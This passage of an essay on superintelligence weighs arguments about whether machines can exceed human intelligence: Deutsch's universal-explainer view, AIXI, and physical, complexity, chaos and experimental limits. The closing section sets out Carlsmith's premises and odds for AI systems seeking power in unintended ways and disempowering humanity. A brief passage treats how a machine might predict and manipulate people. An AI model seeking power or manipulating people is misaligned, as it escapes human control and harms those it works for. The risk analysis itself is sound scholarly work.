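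4. The only remaining possibility is that some explanations are beyond people however much speed and memory they have. Deutsch says this amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

David Deutsch concludes that any person can understand anything that anyone else can. He argues that a true AI would also be a general-purpose explainer, and therefore a person. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes him as saying that there can be "only one type of person". On this view, an ape lacks the right program, and Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to its neurons could give it a human mind.

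Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, at which people struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He argued that if everyone is a universal explainer, these people should be able to explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such differences come from what people have learned and want to learn. Patel then pointed to identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured trait might lead adults to treat both twins alike. Patel's explanation, that brains differ in ability, is simpler. But it would not refute Deutsch, who could say that a slower learner needs only more time or better tools.

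### Following the steps and understanding them

The argument starts from a claim about calculation but draws a conclusion about understanding. One contributor to the discussion of Deutsch's book points out that someone with an endless notebook and endless time could work out a gigantic number without being able to make sense of it. Another mentions John Searle's thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces good answers in the language by following written rules.

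Deutsch can fairly be read as treating explaining as more than computing, but then the mathematics of universal computers no longer supports his conclusion. A universal computer only has to run the programs it receives, whereas an explainer has to come up with explanations. Nobody has proved that human brains can come up with every explanation, and we couldn't find a counterexample ourselves because it would have to be an explanation we can't think of.

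The fourth step also leaves out the possibility that something that isn't supernatural could still be explicable to a larger mind but not to a smaller one. Deutsch would answer that the smaller mind can grow. But a person whose brain gained a great deal of new hardware might be unable to explain their thoughts to anyone without it. A contributor compares this to teaching a kindergartner how group theory applies to semiconductors.

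Deutsch's argument therefore supports the claim that people could become superintelligent, but gives little reason to think that people as they are could keep up. Bostrom could accept the first part. He distinguishes what a mind can do directly from what it can do by first building better minds. He says that if people can eventually build a superintelligence, they can achieve, by building it, whatever it could achieve.

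### A thousand years of reading

Suppose a machine that thinks ten thousand times faster than a person develops a theory in five weeks. That is almost a thousand years of human thought. Following a theory usually takes much less time than finding it, so people might still learn this one in a few years. But if following it also took a thousand years, nobody would live long enough to understand it all, even though every step was within human ability. Generations of scholars could divide the work, but each would understand only a part.

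A theory might also have too many parts to hold in mind. People can hold only about four chunks at once, but they can still manage a great deal if the parts group neatly. If each chunk opens into four smaller ones, five levels are enough for 1,024 facts. People understand large subjects this way, which supports Deutsch's view. But if each of the 1,024 facts affects every other, there are 523,776 pairs to consider. Someone who checked one pair a second would finish in about 145 hours, without ever seeing how all the facts fit together. Bostrom suggests that a machine with a larger working memory might grasp such relationships intuitively.

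The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a partial test of whether more capacity makes a different kind of mind. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it would fill about 60,000 pages. A mathematician who read one page an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 30 years. Alpöge, who produced the proof with Claude, bets that most of it is unnecessary, so its length may reflect how they produced it more than the limits of human understanding.

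Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much deeper than a person could. If the comparison is right, more of a familiar kind of thinking was enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken them in mathematics.

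De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people understanding. It is reasonable to want this from mathematics, but a machine can use a theorem whether or not anyone understands why it is true. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, being able to understand something in principle helps little when it takes too long. For example, a chess player who needs a thousand years to understand the winning move will lose the game.

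### Concepts that people lack

A machine might also think with concepts that people don't have. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from superior ability, unfamiliar goals and ideas that people were merely unlikely to think of. They call a distinction that a model makes internally a "xeno-representation" if no human concept adequately matches it. Researchers could locate such a representation, switch it on and off and measure its effects without being able to say what it means.

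Pierucci and colleagues argue formally that a model with infinitely many possible internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. This is true but proves little, since the same holds for an idealized pendulum, and a real model on a digital computer has only finitely many states. They accept that whether models use concepts that have no finite description is a question for experiments.

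People who lack a concept may still be able to learn it. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can learn the distinction. Four chess grandmasters improved after studying concepts extracted from AlphaZero. A pattern that a model could use but people couldn't learn after years of trying would be much better evidence for Bostrom's view.

### No single ladder

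The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks intelligence consists of many abilities that vary separately, so minds can't be ranked on a single scale and "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he asks how anyone would rank the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. Kelly expects machines to think differently from people, much as airplanes fly differently from birds.

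One mind can beat another on every scale, even though Kelly is right that no single scale is obvious. If Anna runs, swims and cycles faster than Ben, she is the better athlete however much weight we give each sport. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence works roughly this way, because it requires a mind to be far ahead in virtually all domains.

To rule that out, Kelly needs his second argument, that every design involves trade-offs and a general mind will lose to specialists. Trade-offs are severe when resources are fixed, as they are inside a squirrel's skull. A machine can avoid many of them by adding hardware, or by running a separate program for chess. Kelly also notes that no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does, which remains true but describes only the machines built so far.

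Kelly also asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Machines have already passed people in chess and several other abilities, so people are not the limit in those. His claim that there was no sign of exponential progress now looks wrong too, since METR's time horizons double every few months. He could still reply that a time horizon measures only one kind of ability.

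### Scoring every possible task

The mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence combines many abilities into one number. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they imagine an agent that takes turns with an environment. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's score is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in the set *E*.

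| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(*π*) | The universal intelligence of the agent |
| *π* | The agent, a rule for choosing an action from everything that has happened so far |
| *μ* | An environment, a rule for producing the next observation and reward |
| *E* | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| *V*(*π*, *μ*) | The total reward the agent can expect in that environment |
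| *K*(*μ*) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) | The environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit |
| Σ | An instruction to add up the results |

The weights favor simple environments, following the principle that the simplest explanation of the evidence is usually best. Most people say 10 comes after 2, 4, 6 and 8. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expected 58 would do badly in most simple environments.

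Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards scores higher because it can learn a little almost anywhere. Remembering more of the past generally raises its score further, and so does looking ahead. For example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and sliding yields more than five times as much as resting, but only an agent that looks ahead will take this into account. The measure therefore supports the premise that memory and simulation contribute to intelligence.

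The measure ignores speed. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that took a million years over every move would not score any lower. A mind that was only faster than a person's would get the same score as the person, which is in line with Chalmers's view.

### The agent with the highest score

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how AIXI learns by eliminating programs that no longer fit the evidence. In outline, AIXI chooses each action as follows.

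1. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives shorter programs more weight.
2. It discards the programs that conflict with what has happened so far.
3. It works out how much reward the remaining programs predict for each possible course of action, and averages the predictions by weight.
4. It takes the first action of the best course, observes the result and starts again.

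No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate the complexity of every environment. But the theory gives a precise sense in which intelligence could exceed the human level. Suppose a 200-bit program produces a sequence of zeros and ones that looks random. A person might guess wrong half the time forever. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that the number of mistakes made by the prediction method AIXI is based on is at most a fixed multiple of the program's length. After its last mistake, the method would predict the rest of the sequence perfectly.

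Genewein and colleagues add that some computable versions of AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, so nothing in the theory makes progress stop at the human level. However, the simplest versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve steadily, so going beyond the human level could be possible in theory but take too much computation in practice.

The score is also not fully objective, because a program's length depends on the "reference machine" that runs it, which is roughly the choice of programming language. Changing the machine typically adds only a fixed number of bits, but 100 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine whose weights make AIXI expect zero reward forever if it breaks some arbitrary rule, such as never moving. AIXI then follows the rule and never learns that this expectation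 is false. The choice of machine can put AIXI's score close to the minimum, or any computable agent's score close to the maximum. Kelly's objection therefore applies to this score too, since the ranking depends on how much each task counts.

Even with an ordinary reference machine, the weights are a poor guide to practical ability. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the rest determine nearly the whole score. Running a hospital would probably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so skill at it would hardly affect the score.

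AIXI also starts with no knowledge of our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents that start with some can do better on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Genewein and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data as its rival. Even then, a specialized system might do better on particular tests, and AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks becomes very broad.

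### Which people, with which tools

Whether a machine exceeds the human level also depends on which humans it is compared with. As Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress, people with computers can do far more than unaided people. But the comparison becomes absurd if people may use every tool. Genewein and colleagues observe that people could then match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the work. Deutsch's second step has the same problem if it lets people use whatever technology the machine uses.

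To deal with this, Genewein and colleagues limit the experts in their definition to the technology and knowledge available in 2010. These tens of thousands of experts have ten years to work on a problem, which for 20,000 experts amounts to 200,000 years of work. The machine must reliably do better on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Genewein and colleagues also considered a test that a machine would pass if adding a large group of people to it made practically no difference. They rejected it partly because people would still have to decide which results were useful to them.

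| The machine is compared with | What that tests |
|---|---|
| One person with no tools | The limits of a bare brain, which a pocket calculator already beats at arithmetic |
| One skilled person with ordinary tools | Whether the machine could do that person's job |
| The best person in each field, with ordinary tools | Superintelligence in the sense used here, if the machine is far ahead in virtually all fields |
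| Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it |
| People who can use the machine itself | Whether people still add anything |

METR's time horizons belong in the second row because they compare AI agents with skilled professionals working on their own computers. The Riemann proof went beyond what the best individuals had managed, but only on one problem and with a mathematician's help.

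## Limits that would bind any mind

A machine could far exceed every person and still face limits that no design can remove. Genewein and colleagues list several, from the speed of light to the time an experiment takes. They add that such general limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing aging, is possible. The premise that nothing caps machines near the human level depends on how far above that level each limit lies.

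### What physics allows

The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be, and it already affects machines. During one cycle of a processor running at two billion cycles a second, light travels only 15 centimeters. A signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a data center 300 meters long, and in that time the processor at the far end completes 2,000 cycles. The distant parts of a large machine therefore have to do most of their work separately.

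A second limit concerns energy. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information has a minimum cost. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell is less disordered. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much disorder, in the form of heat. The minimum for each bit is

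energy in joules = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × temperature in kelvins × ln 2

which comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and almost the same at body temperature.

A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. (Sandberg gives 1.6 × 10²², because he uses too low an energy per bit.) The brain probably erases far fewer. Sandberg cites a model in which a neuron loses roughly one bit with each spike, so a hundred billion neurons firing once a second would lose 10¹¹ bits a second. In principle, that needs less than a billionth of a watt. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound on what a brain-like computer would use, but it suggests that minds could be far more energy-efficient than the brain without breaking the laws of physics.

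A machine that copied a brain in fine detail would run much closer to the limit. If it simulated each of about 800 trillion synapses with 1,200 operations per millisecond on 20 watts, it could erase only seven bits per operation. It could use more power, a simpler model of the synapse, or a lower temperature, since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion to temperature. It could also use reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, though Sandberg notes that correcting errors would still use energy.

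The remaining physical limits are far more remote. In 1962 Hans Bremermann combined two facts. Mass *m* contains energy *mc*², and quantum mechanics limits how often a system with a given energy can change state. Dividing *c*² by Planck's constant gives a maximum of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of computer. Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on storage in 1981 by considering what would happen if someone dropped an object into a black hole. If the object held too much information, total disorder would fall, which the second law forbids. A sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

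2π*RE* / (*ħc* ln 2)

bits, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The table applies these limits to a brain with a mass of 1.4 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimeters.

| Quantity | Human brain | Physical maximum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | 120 meters a second | 300 million meters a second | 2.5 million |
| Bits erased on 20 watts | 10¹¹ a second, at one bit per spike | 7 × 10²¹ a second | 70 billion |
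| Processing | At most 10²⁵ operations a second, on the estimates in Sotala's survey | 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second | At least 10²⁵ |
| Storage | At most 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in synapses | 2.4 × 10⁴² bits | At least 10²⁷ |

A machine is unlikely to get close to the last two maximums. A computer at Bremermann's limit would have to use all the energy in its mass for computation, and 1.4 kilograms of matter contains as much energy as 30 megatons of TNT. But a machine could fall short of these maximums by a factor of a billion billion and still far exceed a brain.

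### Questions no program can answer

Mathematics sets limits that no amount of hardware can overcome. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop or run forever. The proof assumes that a program can solve the problem and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose a program called Judge always gives the right answer, for any program and any input.
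2. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary. It takes the text of a program and uses Judge to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text. Contrary then does the opposite. It runs forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever".
3. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Judge's answer is "stops", Contrary runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
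4. Judge is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

Some famous questions can be restated as halting problems. A short program can go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew whether it stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

Kurt Gödel had already proved in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and simple enough for a program to list, then some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Turing's result shows why. If such axioms led only to true statements and settled every question about halting, a program could solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one that settled the case. But no program can solve the halting problem. By Gödel's second theorem, such axioms also cannot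 prove their own consistency. A mathematician can add their consistency as a new axiom, but the larger set still leaves some statements unsettled.

These results would favor people over machines only if they did not also apply to human thought. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that they do not, because people can see that certain statements are true even though a given set of axioms cannot prove them. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know the axioms are consistent. They don't know this for complicated axioms, and for simple ones a machine can make the same assumption and reach the same conclusion. If the reply is right, the results limit people as well as machines and don't keep machines at the human level.

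The limit also does not affect most practical work. Under Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result, no general method can establish anything interesting about what an arbitrary program computes. Yet the theorist Lance Fortnow, who mentions the theorem in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), notes that people understood how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to work. A machine that needed to be sure of its software could likewise write programs that were easy to check and avoid the rest.

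### What a million-fold speed-up buys

Many other questions have answers that a program could find given enough time. Aaronson's *P vs. NP for Dummies* gives the example of a search through 2^1,000,000 possible proofs. The sun would go cold before a computer made any real progress. This raises the question of whether some problems have short solutions that nobody can find in a reasonable time.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of someone at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed group is easy to check because it contains only 44,850 pairs. But three billion users can form more than 10^2,200 groups of 300, and nobody knows a method of finding such a group that is significantly faster than trying them all.

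P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Thousands of NP problems, including Fortnow's and planning the shortest tour through a list of cities, are "NP-complete". A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts think no such method exists.

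If they are right, greater speed helps little with the hardest cases. Suppose a problem consists of *n* yes-or-no choices and the only method is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. A million is about 2²⁰, so a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. A computer that checks a trillion combinations a second needs about seven months for 64 choices, and one a million times faster needs about seven months for 84.

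Bremermann's limit is the maximum rate at which a given mass can process information. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at that limit for the present age of the universe, could process about 2³⁰⁷ bits, which is too few to try every combination of even 310 yes-or-no choices.

An AI discovery in October 2026 complicates this argument. In a widely studied problem called 3-SAT, each condition names three yes-or-no choices and requires at least one of them to go a particular way. The question is whether any set of choices satisfies every condition. The exponential time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that 3-SAT with *n* choices takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, roughly as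 *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm, which an internal Claude model found. For a large enough problem, a million-fold speed-up would therefore let a machine handle many more than 20 extra choices.

But "large enough" here means larger than anything that could physically exist. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The discovery is a reason not to treat conjectured limits as proven, but it does not help any real computer.

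### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The best reply to the brute-force argument is that it concerns worst cases, which people seldom meet. Fortnow points out that P and NP could differ even though existing programs work well on the problems people care about. The leading programs for problems like 3-SAT make some choices, follow the consequences until they reach a contradiction, and work out which choices caused it. They then add a rule that prevents the same mistake, which can eliminate an enormous number of combinations. In *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says that people who don't go looking for hard problems will rarely meet one they can't solve.

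An approximate answer is also often enough. A delivery company loses little if its route is 1% longer than the shortest one. The Unique Games Conjecture, now proved, limits approximation too, as Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), but again only in the worst cases.

Codes are the main exception, because their designers choose hard cases on purpose. A computer a million times faster would take about as long to guess a 128-bit key as today's computer would take to guess a 108-bit key. Even a very fast machine might therefore be unable to read a well-encrypted message by guessing the key, and would do better to look for a mathematical weakness in the code or steal the key. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow asks what else a fast method for NP problems would let people do that they cannot do already, and says the examples are running out.

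Experts disagree about when someone will prove that P and NP differ. On November 25, 2026, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. He based this on a run of AI proofs that certain problems cannot be solved faster than some limit, which is the kind of result that P versus NP requires. One showed that the number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* tables grows essentially as *n* to the power 9/4. Aaronson had never expected proving that this power exceeds 2 to be much easier than proving that P and NP differ. Anthropic and OpenAI had also just proved that VP and VNP differ. This algebraic version of the question concerns computations that only add and multiply, and researchers had considered it a warm-up since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

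Eight days later Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. A proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every neural network with every possible setting of its parameters, and Fortnow sees no good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months, and that the Kepler conjecture once looked hopeless for the same reason, because proving it meant ruling out every possible way of stacking spheres.

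Patrick's reply is good, and Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to foresee AI finding proofs for him within five years. But the dispute matters less for the limits of machines than it seems. Aaronson and Fortnow both expect P and NP to differ. A proof that they do would confirm a limit that programmers already work around, without making any problem harder.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Prediction has limits outside mathematics, because a mind has to start from measurements. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a measurement is wrong by *d* and errors grow at rate *k*, the error after time *t* is *d* × e^(*kt*). The forecast is useful until the error reaches *D*, the largest that the user can accept. Solving for the time gives

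*T* = (1/*k*) ln(*D*/*d*)

Suppose errors double every two days, so that *k* is about 0.35 per day. If the first measurement is a hundred times more accurate than the forecast needs to be, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Measuring a thousand times better adds 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes these as logarithmic returns. Brute-force search has the same kind of returns, since each million-fold increase in speed adds only 20 choices. Unlike the errors of a learned model, these forecast errors would remain even if the model were perfect.

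In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimeters and set 5 centimeters apart. If the ball lands slightly to one side of its expected point, it hits a part of the disk that faces a slightly different direction. The bounce doubles that difference in angle, and the error grows as the ball travels to the next disk. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least twice the gap divided by the radius, or 2 × 5/2 = 5.

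An error of 10⁻¹⁰ meters in the ball's starting position, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, over 12 bounces and reaches 2.4 centimeters. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a better start, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Even the most intelligent mind possible, with the best possible equipment, therefore could not predict 12 bounces. Someone who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter could predict about three.

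The limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast is uncertain, but it may also be fairly low. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the traditional limit of two weeks to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. Later studies put the limit somewhat higher. One found that cutting initial errors to a tenth of their size would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others found limits of 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

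Weather may be even less predictable than the formula suggests, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose errors at one scale take eight days to spoil a forecast, errors at half that scale take four days to spread to it, errors at a quarter take two days to spread to the half scale, and so on. Observing ever smaller features then extends the forecast by four days, two days, one day and so on, and the total never exceeds 16 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed in 1969 that some flows behave this way, so that better measurements cannot extend the forecast beyond a fixed limit. Physics Today's *the real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* stresses that this limit is much stricter than the one set by ordinary chaos. In Selz and Craig's simulations, described in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tiny errors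 that begin in areas of rising air reach the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim challenge this limit. They took GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, and repeatedly adjusted its starting conditions until its forecasts matched the actual weather in 2020. Error at ten days fell by 86%. By a common standard, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days, and some skill remained until day 33. But they found the starting conditions with hindsight, and nobody knows how to find them in time for a real forecast. When they put the same conditions into a different model, the error fell by at most 21%. Many of the adjustments must therefore have been compensating for faults in GraphCast.

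*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models don't reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. The models learn from data that leave out small and fast features, so a long forecast from one of them cannot show that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead.

The same omission seems to make the models better forecasters. A version of the Pangu-Weather model that moves forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In a version that moves forward an hour at a time, errors grow more realistically, but the forecasts are useful for only two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the better models learn how small features affect large ones without reproducing the explosive growth of errors in the small ones. They cite an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰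 years of records, whereas AI models do it with about 40. A superintelligence might find other such shortcuts, but if the real limit is between two and four weeks, even a perfect forecaster could predict the weather only about two or three times as far ahead as today's best.

Chaos in people could also limit a machine, since it would have to predict someone to manipulate them. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds chaos at many levels of the nervous system. For example, if a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. As the flashes speed up, its response repeats only every two flashes, then every four, and above 15 flashes a second it becomes chaotic. Researchers disagree about whether normal activity across the whole brain is chaotic. Either way, much of what people do is easy to predict, such as whether they will go to work on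 Monday. Chaos might make someone's exact words in an argument unpredictable but leave their opinions and habits open to influence.

A mind can also often do without long predictions. A given day next July will probably be warmer than one in January, even though nobody can say exactly what its weather will be. Heninger notes that good pinball players avoid the disks by catching the ball with a flipper and aiming it up a ramp, where its path is predictable. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically when left alone but stays upright if its base vibrates fast enough. AI Impacts explains that to control a chaotic system, corrections must arrive faster than the errors grow and act on whatever is causing them. A machine's speed would help most here, since a driver who can react a thousand times a second hardly needs to know where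 the car would drift in a minute.

### Experiments that take years

A mind that can neither predict what will happen nor work around it has to try something and wait for the result. Genewein and colleagues note that the physical world runs in real time, so experiments limit any mind that cannot simulate them accurately enough. Building things also takes time, energy and materials.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a good example. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Insilico says it took 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a candidate ready for further testing. The trials have taken much longer. In one that reported results in 2025, 71 patients took either the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity, while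 those on the placebo lost 20. The groups were too small to establish that the drug works. In September 2026, Insilico gave the first dose in a larger, final-stage trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

The project began in 2019, so it will have taken about 11 years if approval comes in 2030. If the AI had found the molecule instantly, the total would have fallen by only about a seventh. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to computer programs, because the part that can't be sped up limits the time saved. A trial that measures how patients' lungs change over a year takes at least a year, however intelligent its designer is.

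A more intelligent designer could still save time by choosing better drugs. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and each failure can take years. Drugs with stronger effects can also be tested on fewer people. If the effect is twice as large, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it, because random variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. Companies took Covid vaccines from design to emergency approval in under a year, partly because the vaccines worked so well and so many people were catching the disease.

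Simulation can replace some experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes, where researchers might have spent months or years working it out in a laboratory. But it learned from well over 100,000 protein shapes that researchers had already measured. Nobody has comparable data on how whole human bodies respond to new drugs, and collecting it would take years of experiments.

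In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking how much extra intelligence helps and what else limits it, much as economists ask how much a farm's output rises if it gets more land but no more workers. He names five limits: the speed of the outside world; a lack of data; the inherent complexity of some problems, such as those involving chaos; human constraints, such as laws and habits; and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, already have plenty of clever theories but lack data from larger accelerators. Amodei expects these constraints to be severe at first. He thinks intelligence will eventually get around many of them, but never all, by inventing faster experiments and better instruments.

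Amodei nevertheless predicts that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Amodei's tenfold acceleration is possible only if at most a tenth of the time research now takes cannot be shortened. For a century of progress in five years, that share could be at most a twentieth.

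Rentosertib's history makes these figures look too high for medicine, though one drug's schedule doesn't determine a field's rate of progress. Suppose each drug takes ten years and AI lets researchers work on ten times as many at once. After ten years, ten times as many new drugs would arrive each year, even though each still took ten years to develop. The delay still matters to Amodei's forecast, because it leaves no time within the decade for one discovery to build on the results of another. To fit a century of medical progress into a decade, AI would also have to make trials much shorter or replace many of them with simulations. Amodei argues that it can do some of this, which is plausible for drugs with strong and quick effects, but much less so for anything meant to prevent a disease over 20 years.

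The delay depends on the field. A mathematician needs no laboratory, and a programmer can test an idea in seconds. This may be one reason AI has advanced much faster in mathematics and programming than in medicine.

### Which limits come first

Slow experiments already hold machines back, and they will do so more as thinking gets faster, because waiting will take up a larger share of the time. Chaos limits forecasts within weeks. Worst-case complexity already matters for codes and some large planning problems. The speed of light limits any machine that is both very large and very fast. Machines in general are still far from Landauer's limit, and Bremermann's and Bekenstein's limits may never matter. The theorems of Turing and Gödel limit people as much as machines.

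None of the nearer limits puts a general cap on intelligence close to the human level. Heninger and Johnson distinguish two reasons why a machine might have little room to outdo people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that nobody can do it well, like predicting the twelfth bounce of a pinball. People have no advantage over machines at a task where both fail. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that to establish chaos as a cap on intelligence, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that exist. The discoveries of 2026 make that hard to believe about mathematics. In biology, where finding a new regularity usually takes an experiment, a superintelligence could be far ahead of every scientist and still spend much of its time waiting for results.

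## From greater capacity to catastrophic risk

A superintelligence could be dangerous even if it had to wait for experiments. Many writers on AI risk argue that such a machine could end human control of the future, or human life. Besides the claim that a machine could exceed human faculties, their argument requires that greater capacity would give it power over the world, that its goals would differ from people's, and that people would be unable to correct it in time. A machine with enormous abilities but no goals would not threaten anyone by itself, though people could still misuse it.

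### Six premises and their odds

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. The premises concern systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. They need not be superintelligent, since they could be worse than people at many other things. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

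| Premise | Probability | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
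| This will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome will destroy humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He calls his estimate highly unstable, but breaking it into premises helps show where people disagree. The claim that a machine could exceed human faculties mostly supports the first premise. Someone who was certain of that premise and kept Carlsmith's other numbers would raise his original total only from 5% to 8%. More capable systems would also be harder to stop, which makes the fifth premise more likely, but most of the risk still depends on how people build, use and supervise the machines.

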